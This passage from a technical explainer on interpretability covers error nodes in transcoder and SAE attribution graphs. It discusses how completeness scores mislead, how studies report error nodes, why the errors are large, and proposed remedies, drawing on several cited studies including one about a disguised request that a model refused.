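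Long prompts add another source of apparent error. Longer prompts have more active features, and each feature needs its own backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes trace only the most influential features, and they treat the untraced ones as errors while choosing which to trace next. The command-line tool of Hanna and colleagues stops at 7,500 feature nodes by default. If untraced features also count as errors in the final scores, a low score on a long prompt may be partly due to the limit on tracing, and tracing more features would raise it.

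### What the scores leave out

Both scores ignore signs because the first step in computing influence is to take absolute values. The "DA" and basketball features have nearly equal error shares, although error nodes helped activate the first and worked against the second. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, which would leave the "DA" feature's error share at about 13% but cut the basketball feature's from 14% to 6%. Scores computed in these two ways aren't comparable, so researchers need to report which one they used.

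Cancellation can distort the scores in both directions. Suppose two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 to a feature, and an earlier feature contributes +1. The error share is 10/11, or 91%, although the errors cancel and the net input is just the earlier feature's +1. Conversely, with a CLT, an error node can cancel a false contribution from an early feature. Half of this input then counts as explained, even though the explanation is false.

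The scores don't cover attention. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can score highly without explaining why the model moved information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation determines the attention pattern. Error nodes cover only MLP outputs, so none marks this gap. The researchers found many cases where the missing attention computation made their graphs "essentially useless".

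The scores also count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. The inputs to the basketball feature include one labeled "wild west", one labeled "Government", one for "Jordan or Conditioner" and three that the researchers call polysemantic. Together these six supply 9% of the listed input, compared with 13.6% from error nodes. Even clear labels can be wrong. In their work on addition, the researchers first thought that one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct this because they could test every two-digit sum. Features about refusals or harmful requests have no such complete list of inputs to test, so similar mistakes are harder to find.

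It is therefore hard to set a minimum acceptable score. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to find prompts on which the method does badly, not as quantities to maximize. They identified interesting mechanisms in many graphs that contained error nodes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that many of the replication's graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Where the error enters matters as much as the total. A graph with completeness of 0.8 can support a claim about a path whose features get little input from error nodes, but not a claim that depends on one feature if the error enters there. Checking a claim about a path therefore requires repeating the single-feature calculation for every feature on it, and then testing the path by intervening on the original model.

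### How studies report error nodes

Most researchers who build these graphs have the error nodes in their data. Hanna and colleagues' library returns them with every graph. The library also runs on Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and browse attribution graphs without installing anything. Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint replication. How much readers see of the error nodes depends on what the researchers report.

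Ameisen and colleagues present their attribution graphs in two forms. The interactive graphs show error nodes as diamonds, and clicking on a feature lists the error nodes among its inputs. The simplified diagrams, which are much easier to follow, group features into labeled boxes and leave error nodes out. The diagram for "DAG" has boxes for "Digital" and "Analytics" leading to "say DA", but it omits the layer 12 error node, which is the third strongest input to the "DA" feature in the full graph. The researchers say that such circuits are only a partial description. They did not score the diagrams because these often leave out uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that detect that the prompt is a math problem. The published completeness scores therefore describe the pruned graphs, and the diagrams explain less than those graphs do.

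A reader can't tell from the diagram alone how much of each box's input comes from nodes that aren't drawn. Two diagrams may look equally convincing even if error nodes supply 5% of the input to the main features in one and 50% in the other.

Studies that reuse published graphs must also choose whether to count error nodes. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counts small wiring patterns in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia to compare tasks such as arithmetic and factual recall. Its description of the data defines the nodes as features. Including error nodes could affect the results. Because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, they add patterns in which several sources converge on one target, but none in which an error node passes a signal along. A reader interpreting a difference between two tasks needs to know that it doesn't just reflect how well the transcoder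 handled each one.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* selects the most influential nodes of a Neuronpedia graph and works out what its features represent by measuring how they respond to a set of related prompts. The method can label only features, so even good labels need a replacement or completeness score beside them to show how much of the graph consists of features.

Some graphs, such as the transcoder circuits that Dunefsky and colleagues published in 2024, have no error nodes. Their readers are worst off, because nothing in the graph indicates that anything is missing. If the paper includes the feature preactivations, readers can still estimate the gap for a single feature, including any omitted paths, by subtracting the feature's incoming edges and bias terms from its preactivation.

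A paper can avoid most of these problems in a few lines. It should report both scores before and after pruning, the type of transcoder, and how negative weights were handled. For each feature in its proposed mechanism, it should also report the share of input that comes from error nodes.

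## Finding out why error nodes are large, and reducing them

Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which error nodes hide almost everything of interest. The prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a malicious office macro, using misspelled words and randomly mixed capitals to disguise the request, and the model refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The model evidently recognized the request despite the disguise, but error nodes have no inputs, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

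Less extreme failures are common. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from these successes. Error nodes don't cause all of the failures, since missing attention computations also ruin many graphs.

A large error node can have at least four causes, and several can apply at once. The prompt may be unlike the text the transcoder was trained on, the transcoder may lack a feature for some concept, the model may spread one computation over several layers, or the transcoder may introduce errors of its own.

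### Unfamiliar text

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the scrambled request is too unlike typical prompts for the CLT to predict the model's activity well. A second graph, built for the same request in normal spelling, could test this. If the error nodes on the request's words shrink, the spelling was the problem. If they stay large, the CLT probably lacks features for such requests in any spelling. The comparison has to be word by word, because scrambling also changes how the text splits into tokens.

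Training data can cause gaps of this kind. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens and found that a small SAE's errors predicted a larger one's well. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE, which takes less compute, to estimate where a large one will have large errors.

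### Missing concepts and "dark matter"

Ameisen and colleagues call the computation that their features don't capture "dark matter", and they attribute it partly to dictionaries that are too small to cover every concept the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

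A missing feature can also make it look as if the model lacks a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that in only about half of the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for a rhyming word before it started the line ending in that word. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the CLT may lack features for the planned word.

Engels and colleagues devised a test for missing features in SAEs. They took the error e = x − x̂ for many tokens and looked for the matrix b that best predicts it from the original activation x:

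e = b x + remainder

They call b x the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Missing features should appear in the linear error. Suppose x is a sum of features along nearly perpendicular directions, and the SAE never learned the feature along the unit vector d. The error then contains that feature's activation times d, and the matrix d dᵀ recovers this from x.

A feature that the SAE has learned can still cause nonlinear error. Suppose it has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. If its true activation is 0.9, the SAE leaves it out and the error is 0.9. At 1.1, the SAE includes it and the error drops to zero, a jump that no linear map can reproduce.

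The researchers fitted their matrices on 150,000 token activations and tested them on another 97,000, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. In middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Wider SAEs learn more features, so the features that narrower SAEs missed were presumably in the linear error.

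Further tests supported the distinction, but only modestly. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are too small for a researcher to treat linear error as a clean measure of missing concepts. Adding either part back to the original SAE's reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise either.

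These results are for SAEs and may not carry over to transcoders. A transcoder approximates a nonlinear function, so predicting its error from the MLP layer's input would test something different. Predicting the error from the true MLP output, which contains the output directions of any missing features, would be a closer equivalent.

The two kinds of dictionary can also differ greatly on the same layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its learned vectors were much closer to the true ones. Ordinary MLP layers lack this structure, so the gap may be smaller there.

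### Computation spread over several layers

A model may build a feature over several layers, each adding part of it, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer is then given only an incomplete version of the feature, which may be too weak for the dictionary to learn, so it becomes part of the error.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, studied error nodes in Gemma 2 2B, concentrating on those in the residual stream. They used the subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues, with phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", and SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection.

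First they patched single error nodes, replacing the error vector with the one from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number. This alone moved the model towards the wrong verb form, so the error vectors contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

Then they replaced the error vectors at the last word with their averages over the dataset, in every layer except the final two. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with every node averaged. The score fell to 0.13. When they also restored the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant. They had hoped that restoring a single feature for plural subjects would be enough, but they needed to restore a larger group.

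The effect was also spread over many layers. Averaging the errors in a few neighboring early or middle layers lowered the score only slightly, but averaging them across layers 11 to 18 lowered it to about 0.3.

The team took these results as evidence that the earlier error nodes contain intermediate steps in computing the later features. A commenter suggested that the later layers may fail to compute their features simply because an SAE reconstruction without its error is unlike the inputs they normally receive. Restoring the features would then only undo damage caused by the experiment itself. The commenter proposed repeating the test separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error.

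The team replied that this doesn't explain the patching result, and the commenter agreed that it weakened the objection, though both explanations could be partly true. But patching shows only that the errors contain information about the subject. The result would be the same if the SAEs were missing some ordinary features about number. The team tried to settle the question with a dictionary that reads from several layers at once, but too many of its features never activated for it to be useful.

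Their scores also depend on which prompts they kept. The scale divides by the gap between the full model and the fully averaged one, so scores become extreme when the model hardly prefers either verb. The team therefore kept only the third of prompts on which the model strongly favored the right verb. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.53. Papers that report such scores should show how they vary between prompts.

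These findings, like those of Engels and colleagues, concern SAEs on the residual stream rather than on MLP outputs. To test for spread-out computation in attribution graphs, one can train a CLT and PLTs with the same number of active features and compare their errors at the same location. CLT features can write to many layers, so a CLT should have less trouble with features that the model builds up gradually. Ameisen and colleagues found lower reconstruction error with CLTs, which fits this explanation. But a CLT can also lower its error by skipping steps in the model's computation, which makes it less faithful to the model's mechanisms.

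### Error that comes from the dictionary itself

An SAE can have the right features in its dictionary and still leave error because its encoder selects the wrong ones. To measure this effect, Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's feature vectors but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best combination of the same number of features. This reduced total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder was a minor cause of the error. The rest of the nonlinear error must come from the feature vectors themselves, the limit on how many can be active, or structure in the model that no short sum of features can express.

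The random starting weights used in training also play a role. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data with different starting weights learn substantially different features. This suggests training two transcoders that differ only in their starting weights and comparing their error vectors on the same prompt. Any part that appears in only one of the vectors comes from that transcoder, not the model. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the transcoder features that closely copy single neurons recur across training runs, so most of the differences probably involve other features.

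### Larger dictionaries

The first remedy Ameisen and colleagues list is to train larger replacement models on more data, which should help most when concepts are missing. As their CLTs grew from 300,000 features to the largest sizes, the features also scored better on two automated measures of interpretability.

But larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and individual features became less general as the CLT grew. Someone reading a graph then has to group many narrow features by hand, and a mechanism that works the same way on two prompts may appear as different features in each graph.

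Enlarging a CLT also adds more parameters than enlarging a PLT by the same number of features. In a model with L MLP layers, a CLT feature that reads at layer ℓ needs L − ℓ + 1 decoder vectors. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, this averages (L + 1)/2 per feature, or 9.5 for the 18-layer model, compared with 1 for a PLT. Storage can be a problem for both types. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in their joint replication that saving the activations for a billion tokens from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. Most researchers have to use a smaller buffer that they keep refilling.

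Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error barely fell as their SAEs got wider. If this carries over to replacement models, increasing width alone will also stop helping at some point. The error did fall when more features were active per token, but activating more features makes the graph denser, leaving the reader with less unexplained input and more nodes to understand.

### Different architectures

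Changing the transcoder's design could help if the current design can't express what the model does. The joint replication tried several variants on GPT-2. One was the incremental CLT, in which each feature has one encoder and one decoder at every layer, and its activity at a layer is the running total from all its encoders up to that layer. Incremental CLTs need about as much computation as PLTs with the same number of features. They did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of parameters. They also did about as well as full CLTs once the researchers added a skip connection, a linear path from the layer's input to its output.

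Skip connections had mixed results elsewhere. On GPT-2 they did not improve the replacement scores of PLTs, possibly because they also carry forward errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B they helped overall, but less than CLTs did. A design that fails on one small model may still be worth trying on another.

A more radical option is to drop the learned dictionary. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that leaves the model's forward pass intact and changes only the backward pass, so that attributions become linear. Its nodes are input tokens, output logits and the MLP neurons whose attribution exceeds a threshold. The method reconstructs nothing, so it has no reconstruction error, but it omits the contribution of neurons below the threshold.

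*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of neurons performed as well as SAE circuits of equal sparsity and reproduced findings from the CLT papers. This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both CLTs and PLTs substantially outperformed neurons. But their comparison kept the neurons with the highest activations, while *ADAG* keeps those with the most effect on the output. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect, so this difference may explain part of the disagreement. SAE circuits may also be an easier standard to match than transcoder graphs. Neuron circuits are also harder to read, since many neurons are polysemantic and hard to label.

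### Training on the model's predictions

Standard training penalizes reconstruction errors by their size, whether or not they affect anything later in the model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training the replacement model in a more end-to-end way, so that its errors disrupt later layers less. Error nodes could then have less influence on a graph even if they stayed the same size.

In the joint replication, researchers tested one version of this on PLTs with skip connections for GPT-2. They ran all the transcoders together without error nodes, compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original model's, and trained the transcoders to reduce this difference along with the usual reconstruction error.

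| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model's predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved considerably, but the graphs got slightly worse. This is probably because the new objective rewards any change that corrects the final output, including changes in late layers that compensate for errors in early ones. Such changes don't reduce the errors at each layer that the graph records. The researchers suggest giving reconstruction error more weight, or training the whole replacement model to match the original's activations instead of its predictions. They tried neither, so one failed attempt on a small model is weak evidence against end-to-end training in general.

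### Training on the text of interest

If a prompt comes from a narrow field, training a dictionary on that field lets more of its features represent the relevant concepts. Ameisen and colleagues propose finetuning an existing replacement model on the field. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 question-and-answer examples totaling 50 million tokens. The SAEs read the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

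At every sparsity level, they explained 15–20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs, and inserting their reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions less. Their features were also more useful for medicine. For example, one responds to infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text included one for the word "often".

A linear map predicted the remaining error less well, as one would expect if the specialized SAEs had learned features that the general ones lacked. But O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear share than for Gemma Scope. Specialization therefore seems to help with missing concepts but not with the part of the error that larger dictionaries also fail to remove.

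These gains are for SAEs trained from scratch, so finetuned transcoders may improve by more or less. A dictionary trained on medical text is also likely to do badly on other topics, so researchers who study many kinds of prompt would need several dictionaries, whose features they couldn't easily compare. For the scrambled request, the training data would have to include disguised requests and refusals, and researchers would have to know in advance to include them.

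### Tracing back from error nodes

The last proposal is to find out what causes the error, without making it smaller. Ameisen and colleagues suggest developing a way to trace back from an error node to the features and tokens before it. For instance, one could ask how much the error vector would change if an earlier feature were slightly stronger. Nobody would be able to label the error node, but the reader would see what leads into it.

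Circuits built from SAEs already have edges of this kind, estimated from gradients. The AI Safety Camp team examined these edges in the subject-verb circuit and found that error nodes in the earlier layers were connected mostly to one another and hardly at all to features. They warn that they may be overinterpreting this pattern, but if it is real, tracing back from one error node will often lead only to another.

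Engels and colleagues measured how much of an SAE's error earlier features can predict. They used the SAE outputs for the attention layer, the MLP layer and the residual stream just before layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each linearly predicted only 6–10% of the total error. A method that also follows nonlinear effects might recover more, but its edges would no longer add up exactly.

Even a rough version could help with the scrambled request. If the edges into the error nodes showed that two or three of the disguised words contributed most to the refusal, researchers could change those words and check whether the model still refused.
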